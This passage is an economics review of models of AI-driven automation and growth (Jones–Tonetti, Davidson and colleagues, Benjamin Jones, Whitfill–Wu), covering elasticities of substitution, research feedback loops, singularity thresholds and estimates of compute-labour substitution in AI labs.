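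Spending on computers provides more direct evidence, though only about one kind of machine. The share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing became vastly cheaper and more plentiful, as we would expect if σ is below 1. Computers also took over new tasks during those years, which should have raised their share, so the fall is even stronger evidence of complementarity.

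### Seventy years of automation

To measure the past, Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machines' lead.

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from all other sources of productivity, such as better products or a better allocation of resources. The machines' lead is how many percentage points faster machine productivity grows each year than human productivity.

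Government data imply that effective labour in the US private business sector, meaning labour productivity adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which accounts for 1.43 × 1.7 = 2.4 points of that growth and leaves a baseline of −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, 1.3 points above the baseline, and capital earned 35 percent of income, so the machines' lead must have been about 1.3/0.35, or 3.6 points using unrounded figures.

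The calculation assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If newly automated tasks used more labour than the average remaining task, the true lead would be larger, so 3.6 points is a lower bound.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent, so further improvements would have added little to growth. If automation had stopped in 1987, the car industry would have lost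 at least 57 percent of its TFP growth over the next 30 years, and computer makers at least 20 percent.

The automation rate of 1.7 percent is based on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti used its Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. For private business, the estimated automated share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The next table shows how the results for private business depend on the automation rate and on σ.

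| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

Changing σ alters the size of the machines' lead but not the main historical finding. Halving the automation rate removes that finding, because nearly all TFP growth could then have come from better workers and other sources. The lower bound on the machines' lead falls close to zero, and in the software industry it becomes negative.

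If the rate were half as high, machines would now do about 64 percent of tasks instead of 81 percent. An error of that size seems possible. ChatGPT was instructed to include only tasks that already existed at the start of the period, so its lists leave out human work that appeared later. It was also instructed not to neglect tasks that are fully mechanised. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve them.

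The two uncertain parameters, σ and the automation rate, also constrain each other. If σ is 0.5 and automation proceeds at the full rate of 1.7 percent, people and all other sources together would have to have become 0.9 percent less productive every year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. To avoid this decline, σ must be below roughly 0.26 at the full automation rate, but it can be as high as 0.63 at half that rate. Someone who thinks tasks are easier to substitute should therefore also think that less automation has happened.

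### Two calibrations and three long-run structures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, in line with the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. New ideas improve machines a lot and people slightly, and better machines lead firms to automate more tasks. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, as in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, but here research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. Investment is 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and population grows by 1 percent a year.

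The slow calibration matches private business, where the machines' lead is 3.6 percentage points a year. The fast one matches the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points, and applies that speed to the whole economy. They differ mainly in how much machine productivity rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The rise is 4.13 percent in the slow calibration and 9.96 percent in the fast one.

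Each calibration has three versions, which differ in how good machines can become at the hardest tasks. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, humans always do 3 percent of tasks. In the third, which Jones and Tonetti treat as their baseline, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without reaching it. All three versions fit the data since 1950 equally well, because they differ only in tasks that nobody has automated yet.

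| Long-run structure | Slow calibration | Fast calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task | Close to ordinary growth for 75 years, then a singularity | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Close to ordinary growth for 75 years, then a very slow climb towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| 3% of tasks always need people | Close to ordinary growth for 75 years, and eventually 0.5% a year | A surge, and eventually 0.5% a year |

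In the slow calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether machines can ever do the last few tasks makes no practical difference over that period. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to between 2.5 and 3 percent by 2075. Income is 3 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060.

Some of that mild acceleration comes from a fading drag on productivity rather than from AI feeding back into research. To match the past, the slow calibration includes a drag of 0.6 percentage points a year from "other" productivity, which Jones and Tonetti assume fades gradually to zero. That change alone could eventually add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, about as much as the whole increase by 2075.

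In the fast calibration, income per person is already growing 4.2 percent a year when the simulation starts in 2020. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In Jones's May slides, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The actual economy has not followed this path so far. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker showed no break in output growth. Jones and Tonetti describe the two calibrations as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them.

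People would still become very rich even if some tasks could never be automated. If the automated share rises from 81 to 97 percent and machines can do unlimited amounts of those tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 3 percent. At σ = 0.3, the model's equations imply that income per person would reach about 18 times today's level, before counting any improvement in people's own productivity. Growth would then fall to 0.5 percent a year, because only people's own productivity would still be improving.

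### The feedback measure Φ

When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, one number determines whether growth stays finite. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and it plays the same role as the loop gain in the model by Aghion and colleagues. In terms of the idea production function,

Φ = (λ/β) × (η_L + (capital share/labour share) × η_K),

where η_L and η_K are the percentages by which human and machine productivity rise when ideas increase by 1 percent, and the shares are their long-run values. Capital's share settles at about 36 percent, so the ratio of the shares is 0.57. With λ/β = 1/3 and η_L = 0.5, Φ is 0.95 in the slow calibration and 2.06 in the fast one.

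As with the loop gain, a value above 1 leads to a singularity. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at

Φn/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. With n = 1 percent and Φ = 0.95, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. At Φ = 0.90 it is 9 percent, and at 0.98 it is 49 percent. The denominator is so close to zero that an error of a few hundredths in Φ changes the forecast by a factor of two or more, and nobody can estimate Φ that precisely.

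Small errors in the inputs can also change whether growth becomes explosive. The next table shows how far each input must move from its value in the slow calibration, with the others held fixed, before it does.

| Input | Slow calibration | Value at which Φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, λ/β | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Long-run capital share | 36% | 38% |
| Effect of ideas on machines, η_K | 4.13 | 4.38 |
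| Effect of ideas on people, η_L | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.30 | 0.33 |

All of these changes are well within the uncertainty. Capital's actual share of income was already 42 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti chose the value of 0.5 for people by introspection, because they doubt that a graduate today without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better than one in 1950 did.

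A small error in the March draft shows how close the model is to explosive growth. The long-run capital share equals 1/(μ(1 − σ)), where μ measures how quickly machines' advantage declines in the hardest tasks. The draft gives μ = 3.46, which would imply a capital share of 41 percent and Φ = 1.13, making growth explosive. But the published values of Φ follow from μ = 3.93, which the draft lists for the other parameter of the same curve. The two values appear to be swapped.

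However, crossing the threshold changes little for a long time. For a single variable with feedback Φ above 1, Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinity arrives after

1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

years. With initial growth of 2 percent a year, that is about 500 years at Φ = 1.1. For the fast calibration the rule gives about 23 years, while the full simulation takes almost 40. Jones and Tonetti call the rule a rough approximation, because their full model has two interacting variables instead of one.

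The model's long-run outcome changed between successive drafts, but its forecast for the next few decades hardly did. In January, the slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) used σ = 0.5 and gave Φ = 1.40, so even the baseline ended in infinite income, after about 180 years by the same rule. In March, σ was 0.3 and the baseline stayed finite. Yet the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent in January, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in Jones's May slides. The gain changed so little partly because Jones and Tonetti refit the other parameters whenever they change σ. A lower σ makes weak links limit output more, but it also changes how fast machines must have been improving to explain the past.

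### Will parameters from the past still hold?

Refitting the model to historical data helps only if history is a good guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the model a reasonable way to measure past automation, but doubts that its parameters will stay the same. AI could lower β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them choose better experiments.

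If AI lowered β from 3 to 2, Φ in the slow calibration would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, and by the rule above income would become infinite in about 115 years. This would take about 55 years at β = 1.5 and 27 at β = 1. Coey's objection therefore needs only a modest fall in β to produce an eventual explosion, but a large one to produce it within a few decades through this channel alone. The calculation leaves out any sudden jump in automation.

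Coey also objects to the model's equations. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas that improves machines in every task, so researchers cannot concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards would be greatest. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third input that investment can multiply, and letting machines help people with tasks that haven't been automated.

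Even a small version of the last of these changes could matter. If tools made people's own productivity grow by 1 percent a year instead of 0.5, and η_L rose in proportion, Φ in the slow calibration would be 1.12. In the version where some tasks always need people, long-run growth would double to 1 percent. Using the fast calibration doesn't resolve these structural objections, because it only makes machines improve faster within the same equations.

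In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines can improve at the bottleneck tasks because doing a task generates data that makes machines better at it. If tasks are strongly complementary (low σ), the economy has to keep doing the tasks at which machines are poor. This generates data on those tasks and leads to full automation in the long run. When σ is high enough relative to the returns from extra data, capital can instead concentrate in tasks that already have plenty of data, and some human work may survive.

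If the capital stock is fixed, automation can be fast at first but always becomes slow in the long run. The human share of tasks eventually falls as a power of time, for example in proportion to 1/t. In that example, it halves between year 10 and year 20, but the next two halvings take 20 and 40 years. At the constant rate Jones and Tonetti measured, every halving takes about 41 years. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, however, income becomes infinite at a finite date even though tasks are complements.

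The two models differ on wages. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, labour keeps about 64 percent of income, so wages grow with output. In Farboodi and colleagues' fully automated case, wages rise for a while and then stagnate, because machines keep taking over the tasks whose scarcity had been raising pay.

### Could automation simply come sooner?

Peter McCluskey accepts most of the model but expects faster growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of a later draft of the Jones–Tonetti paper, which uses σ = 0.2. He thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and that σ will stop mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human.

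McCluskey argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, from systems that learn one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. He cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and he expects the same pattern in physical work. He thinks the main remaining obstacle is robot hardware, which he considers an ordinary engineering problem.

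He also says that the model would produce his growth rate under his assumptions. A rough calculation supports this. When capital's share is stable, income per person grows at about the rate at which people improve plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.2, 30 percent growth requires x to be about 24 percent, compared with 1.7 percent in the past and 4 percent at the start of the fast calibration.

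Capital would have to keep pace, though. If investment is 20 percent of output and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, the capital stock can grow by 30 percent a year only if each dollar of capital produces $1.75 of output a year, compared with about 40 cents today. Either machines would have to become much more productive relative to their cost, or people would have to save far more.

McCluskey claims that σ will stop mattering, which is right for human bottlenecks because a fully automated economy has none. But he expects other weak links, such as energy, to replace them, and how much those slow growth will depend on how easily the economy can substitute for them. He also accepts that people may keep doing some care work and sport, but argues that growth doesn't need these services. Baumol's cost disease would still slow measured growth as spending shifted towards them.

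Jones and Tonetti expect a longer wait for faster growth because of the tasks that machines can't yet do. Rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a confused patient with dementia at night all seem likely to need people for decades. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In his May slides, he uses self-driving cars to show how long the last steps can take. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars competed in a 2005 race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

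That example describes the kind of specialised system that McCluskey thinks general-purpose learning has replaced, so it doesn't settle the argument between them. Measuring the automation rate could settle it. Over five years, the slow calibration's starting rate would automate about 8 percent of the tasks that people still do, and the fast calibration's would automate 18 percent. The rate that McCluskey's growth forecast requires would automate about 70 percent, which even a crude measure of automation would detect.

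## Automated research across linked sectors: the Davidson–Halperin–Houlden–Korinek model

Jones and Tonetti use one stock of ideas for the whole economy, so AI cannot improve faster than other technology in their model. Davidson and colleagues give software, computer hardware and general technology separate idea production functions, and let progress in each speed up research in the others. Once AI does 13 percent of the tasks that people do today, growth in their model explodes under the main parameter values, meaning that it keeps accelerating until it reaches a singularity.

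### From one loop to four

Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs AI workers, and a 1 percent improvement in software lets the same chips run 1 percent more of them. If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, and tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1), research effort rises by f_S percent. That supports a further improvement of f_S/β_S percent before discovery slows to its earlier pace. As in the one-sector case, progress accelerates if f_S/β_S is above 1.

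Better hardware also increases the number of AI workers, because each dollar buys more computing. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the hardware loop, f_H/β_H, has a strength of 0.5. Neither can sustain acceleration alone. But better software and better chips each add AI workers to both kinds of research, so the loops' strengths add up to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

The general model allows other patterns of links between sectors. For example, if two technologies helped only each other's research, the strengths of the two links would be multiplied rather than added.

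In the last step, the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips. If AI does a share f_Y of the labour tasks in goods production, 1 percent more AI workers raise output by f_Y percent once ordinary capital has caught up. That pays for f_Y percent more chips. The same increase in AI workers also raises general technology by f_A/β_A percent, where f_A is the share of general research that AI does. As in the one-sector model, this raises output by 1/(1 − α) times that percentage once ordinary capital has adjusted, where 1 − α is labour's share of income.

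Adding the four effects gives the condition for explosive growth:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1.

The left side is the loop gain, the percentage by which the AI workforce eventually grows further after an initial 1 percent increase. Without the software and hardware terms, the condition rearranges into the one in Aghion and colleagues' model with η = 1, so the older model is a special case of the new one and the effect of the extra sectors is easy to measure.

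With β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 60 percent, the special case requires AI to do 65 percent of today's human tasks in both goods production and general research. Adding software research with β_S = 1 lowers the threshold to 39 percent. Also adding hardware research with β_H = 0.2 lowers it to 13 percent.

### Where the values of β come from

The hardware and economy-wide estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The hardware figure follows from two annual rates. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, means growth of 35 percent a year, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Over the same decades, progress per researcher in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered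 an earlier draft of the paper. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1), β is the second rate divided by the first, 6.8/35 ≈ 0.2.

This value is low even though Bloom and colleagues use chips as a leading example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping Moore's Law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but chips improved so much over those years that each proportional improvement made the next one only slightly harder.

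The estimate also depends on how progress is measured. If useful computing per dollar had grown half as fast as transistor counts, with the same research effort, β_H would be about 0.4. The measure of research effort is a further problem. Korinek and colleagues explain that Bloom and colleagues divide R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their measure includes laboratories and machines, which extra AI workers would not supply.

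GATE uses almost the same value for hardware (λ/β = 5.2, or β ≈ 0.19 if λ is 1). This only weakly confirms the value, because 5.2 is so close to 35/6.8 that both models probably rely on the same data.

The software estimate is the least certain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, estimates λ/β for five kinds of software. The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, with an estimate of 0.825, which implies a β of 1.2 if λ = 1. The next table converts all five estimates into values of β_S and thresholds for equal automation in every sector.

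| Software | λ/β (90% interval) | β_S | Threshold, all sectors | Does full automation of software research suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.825 (point estimate) | 1.2 | 14% | No |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 11–14% | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 10–14% | Unclear |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 7–13% | Yes |
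| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 0.3 to 4.1 | 10–15% | Unclear |

The data therefore don't settle whether automating software research would be enough by itself, but the threshold for equal automation hardly depends on the answer. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that even the chess estimate is unreliable. Programmers may put more work into an engine because it is improving quickly, which would reverse cause and effect. Simply dividing one growth rate by another also probably overstates the returns considerably. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill called the data and assumptions behind this debate shakier than most people realise.

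### Testing the 13 percent threshold

Davidson and colleagues' main values are β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1. If AI automates software and hardware research equally, and nothing else, the threshold is 17 percent automation. If it automates only hardware research, the threshold is 20 percent. Fully automating software research alone gives a loop gain of exactly 1.

These thresholds show how important hardware is. Automating a hardware research task adds five times as much to the loop gain as automating a goods task, and about nine times as much as automating a general research task. The next table uses different values of β.

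| Values of β | Threshold, all sectors | Gain from fully automating software research alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main values | 13% | 1.0 |
| β_A = 1.67 (Ekerdt and Wu) | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| β_S = 2 | 14% | 0.5 |
| β_H = 0.4 | 20% | 1.0 |
| β_H = 1 | 28% | 1.0 |
| β_S = 2 and β_H = 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| β = 3.1 in all three research sectors | 46% | 0.3 |

The 13 percent threshold depends mostly on β_H and changes little with β_S or β_A. No values of β can raise it to 100 percent, because if AI did every task in goods production, the first term of the condition would equal 1, and any automated research would push the gain above 1. The claim that partial automation is enough therefore follows from the model's structure.

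The claim about software alone is much less robust. At β_S = 1, any automation in another sector makes growth explosive, but at β_S = 2, explosive growth would require the other sectors to be about 8 percent automated, or 20 percent if β_H were also 1.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier essay that uses the same mathematics, puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent. The essay is from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. For chip technology, its estimate is about 65 percent. The second estimate is surprisingly low if β_H is near 0.2, since fully automated hardware research would then have a loop gain of about 5.

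Growth rises sharply even before the economy reaches the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 8 percent of tasks doubles long-run growth. The loop condition gives a similar figure if the numbers of workers and researchers grow at the same rate. Long-run growth is then 2.3 times its original rate at 8 percent automation, 3.7 times at 10 percent and 9 times at 12 percent. For anyone concerned with very fast growth rather than a true singularity, the exact threshold therefore matters less than how close the economy is to it.

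### A singularity in six years

The condition does not determine when output would become infinite, so Davidson and colleagues estimated this with a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and that tasks are not complements. Under these assumptions, output becomes infinite within six years.

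The loop gain in this simulation is about 1.33, with software research contributing 1 and hardware research 0.25. How soon growth explodes depends as much on the starting growth rate as on the loop gain. According to the column, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency roughly triples each year. An economy that starts with 2 percent growth would take far longer to explode at the same loop gain.

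A rough reconstruction reproduces the date. Suppose software efficiency initially triples each year, hardware initially improves 30 percent a year, and the economy spends a constant share of output on chips and can replace its whole stock of chips at once. The AI workforce is about 1,300 times larger after three years and about 3 billion times larger after five. Output is only a quarter higher after three years and has not quite doubled after five, because AI does 5 percent of goods tasks. Nearly all the growth in output comes in the final year.

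The date of the singularity is very sensitive to β_S. If β_S is 1.2, as the chess data suggest, the same reconstruction takes roughly two to three decades to reach a singularity. At β_S = 2, the loop gain is 0.83 and there is no singularity.

The simulated explosion also depends on software improving without limit. In the reconstruction, software passes GATE's ceiling of 10,000 times the 2025 level during the fourth year. With such a ceiling, software would stop contributing to the loop, the gain would fall to 0.33, and the explosion would end before output had doubled.

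### If tasks are complements

All these results assume σ = 1, which rules out weak links. In the column, Davidson and colleagues describe bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI. When σ is below 1, the condition depends on AI's share of spending on labour tasks in each sector, as in the one-sector model. That share falls as AI workers become plentiful, an effect they call "endogenous dampening".

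Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth can survive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset the dampening. The CES formula shows how quickly that is. To keep AI's share of spending constant, the ratio of automated to human tasks must grow at

(1 − σ) × growth of the number of AI workers per person.

At σ = 0.5, for example, if the number of AI workers per person quadruples, the ratio of automated to human tasks must double to keep AI's share of spending constant. The next table starts with AI doing 13 percent of tasks and receiving 13 percent of spending. It shows how many tasks AI must do to keep that share of spending as the AI workforce grows.

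| Growth of AI workforce per person | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16% | 32% | 43% |
| 100 times | 19% | 60% | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 23% | 83% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 times | 37% | 99.3% | 99.96% |

When tasks are complements, the automated share has to keep rising from 13 percent. In the reconstructed six-year simulation, the AI workforce grows about 1,300-fold in three years. At σ = 0.5, AI would have to do about two thirds of the tasks outside software research by the end of the third year to keep its share of spending there at 5 percent. By the date of the singularity, it would have to do all of them.

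Jones and Tonetti estimate that past automation was much slower, at about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. At that pace and with σ = 0.5, AI starting from 13 percent of tasks could keep its share of spending only if the AI workforce grew by less than about 26 percent a year. That limit would fall towards 3.4 percent as fewer human tasks remained. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to the column.

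The paper's conclusion that bottlenecks do not overturn the result is correct, but it depends on a much stronger assumption than the headline figure suggests. Someone who doubts that AI will soon do most human work could accept 13 percent automation and still reject the predicted explosion. The extension also assumes the pace of automation. A fuller test would need an equation for how AI learns new tasks, such as the one in Farboodi and colleagues' model.

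### How much bottlenecks slow research

Benjamin Jones (2025) studies the same problem within a single field in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people, and research combines many tasks with σ below 1. Prices do not change, and discoveries do not increase the research budget. The model therefore cannot produce an explosion, but it shows how much faster AI could make research before any feedback begins.

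If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they do, the speed of progress is multiplied by at most

[(labour share of research spending) × (share of today's human tasks that people keep)]^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely good machines that take over no new tasks would speed up research only 2.25-fold. This figure is optimistic, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI does not replace. If AI could perform only half of the non-labour tasks, the maximum speed-up would be 1.44-fold. The next table applies the formula to wider automation.

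| Human research tasks AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 48 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. At σ = 0.5, AI must take over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks to do this, however capable it is. If it automates 60 percent of them, machines must also become about 100 times more productive. At 80 percent, a tenfold improvement is enough, so automating more tasks is worth more than making AI superhuman at a few.

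Automation alone is not enough either. If machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending, automating all the remaining tasks at the same average productivity makes progress only 2.25 times as fast.

Davidson and colleagues find that with σ = 1, the threshold for a singularity is automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector. But with σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour in 13 percent of the human tasks raises researchers' effective labour by at most 32 percent, if the people who did those tasks move to others.

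The evidence for a low σ is more direct for research than for the whole economy. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied teams in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that teams' inputs were complements in apparently all of them. The median estimate corresponds to σ ≈ 0.5. But they compared teams made up of different people, and substitution between people and machines may work differently.

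Jones also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It vastly improved one important step in drug research but did not speed up drug development nearly as much. This shows that improving a single task can have a limited effect, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that could do most of the steps.

These limits vary by field. Superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, but experiments would limit progress in particle physics and drug development. Davidson and colleagues' assumption of complete automation is therefore most plausible for software research. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, however, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get conflicting results on whether researchers can substitute for it.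 The assumption is less plausible for hardware, where new designs need to be manufactured and tested, and hardware contributes most to the 13 percent threshold.

Bottlenecks also slow discovery within each field, and the fields with the slowest progress then limit growth across the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". A breakthrough in chip design would therefore raise total output much less than it improved chips, unless the resulting AI could do many other kinds of work.

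### Two models with the same co-author

Anton Korinek helped develop both this model and the 2030 scenarios published a few months later. AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas in 2030 by only 0.07, 0.20 or 0.61 percent, depending on the scenario.

The difference does not come from how much work AI does. The extreme scenario's inputs imply that AI automates 27 percent of the economy's labour tasks (50% × 60% × 90%), twice Davidson and colleagues' threshold. Putting 27 percent into their condition gives a loop gain of 2.0.

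It doesn't come from the economy-wide β either. Korinek and colleagues use 2.86, but they derive it from the same estimate of 3.1 by changing the units. They measure ideas by their effect on workers' productivity instead of TFP, and research by the goods it uses instead of the number of researchers, which gives 0.6 × 3.1 + 1 = 2.86.

Most of the difference comes from feedback. The scenarios have no separate software or hardware sectors, and new ideas help further research only by raising GDP. Research's share of GDP rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI. A 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas raises output, and so research spending, by at most 1 percent, which supports a further rise in the stock of 1/2.86 = 0.35 percent. The loop gain is therefore at most 0.35, so growth cannot become explosive whatever share of work AI automates.

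The short horizon also leaves out most of the gain from extra research. Research spending in the extreme scenario is 32 percent above its no-AI path by 2030. If it stayed there, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent higher, but most of that increase would take decades.

The third reason is that research in the scenarios uses the same mix of work as the rest of the economy, including physical tasks that AI cannot do. With σ at 0.5, these tasks complement cognitive work, so a shortage of physical work limits research even when cognitive work is cheap. Davidson and colleagues' simulation avoids this problem because it has no complementary tasks and its strongest feedback loop is software research, which needs little physical work.

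Automated research has a small effect in the scenarios because they tie research to GDP, so AI raises research spending by only a third. If research input had instead jumped tenfold in mid-2026 and stayed there, with no other change to the scenarios' equation for ideas, the stock of ideas in 2030 would be about 36 percent above its no-AI path, rather than 0.6 percent. The horizon of three and a half years is therefore long enough for automated research to have a large effect, even with a high β.

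## Compute and labour in AI research: one dataset, two opposite estimates

If chips for experiments are scarce, millions of AI systems doing research may achieve little more than thousands of people do. How much they achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and labour, and until 2025 nobody had a good estimate of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI arguing that the two are complements, using elasticities from other parts of the economy, such as Oberfield and Raval's. Whitfill and Wu then produced the first estimates based on AI companies' own choices. They fitted two equations to the same 27 observations and got opposite answers about whether compute and labour are complements or substitutes.

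### From company budgets to an elasticity

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year. Headcounts come from the data firm PitchBook and include all staff, not only researchers. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from sources like job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rent for the chips each company probably used, adjusted for chip speed.

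The research compute figures have the weakest source. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year.

The method assumes that companies minimise costs. A company that wants a given amount of research effort will adjust its compute K and staff H until an extra dollar spent on either adds the same amount. In a CES function, the extra effort from a unit of compute, relative to that from a worker, is proportional to (H/K)^(1/σ). Setting this equal to the price of compute p divided by the wage w, and taking logarithms, gives

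ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p).

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 0.5 raises its compute per employee by 41 percent, and a company with σ = 2 quadruples it. Whitfill and Wu estimate a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their second equation counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test on a small model may not show what works on a large one, so experiments may have to grow with the models. If a frontier training run takes T units of compute, research compute of K pays for K/T experiments of that size, at a price of p × T each. Putting these into the first equation gives

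ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T.

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of perfect complements. (Smaller experiments may be informative too. If a run a thousandth of the size of a frontier run is enough, the same budget buys 1,000 times as many experiments, but a constant factor like this does not affect the estimate.)

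### Why one change reverses the answer

A made-up example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, compute per employee rises 100-fold, and frontier training runs grow 1,000-fold. Companies' spending on compute then rises tenfold relative to their spending on wages.

Under the first equation, compute became ten times cheaper and companies used 100 times more of it per employee, so σ is 2. Under the second, an experiment became 100 times more expensive relative to wages, because the compute needed for each run grew faster than the price of compute fell. Experiments per employee fell only tenfold, so σ is 0.5. The share of spending on compute rose under the first equation because companies bought much more of a cheaper input, and under the second because they cut experiments by less than the price rose.

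The assumed ratio of one third is a particular problem for the second equation because it fixes K/T, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second equation's estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so it is not surprising that it explains 98 percent of the variation, compared with 86 percent for the first equation.

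Later evidence casts doubt on the ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The ratio and this estimate may define training differently. An error in the ratio does not matter if it is the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it has been.

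Whitfill and Wu also re-estimated both equations with other samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
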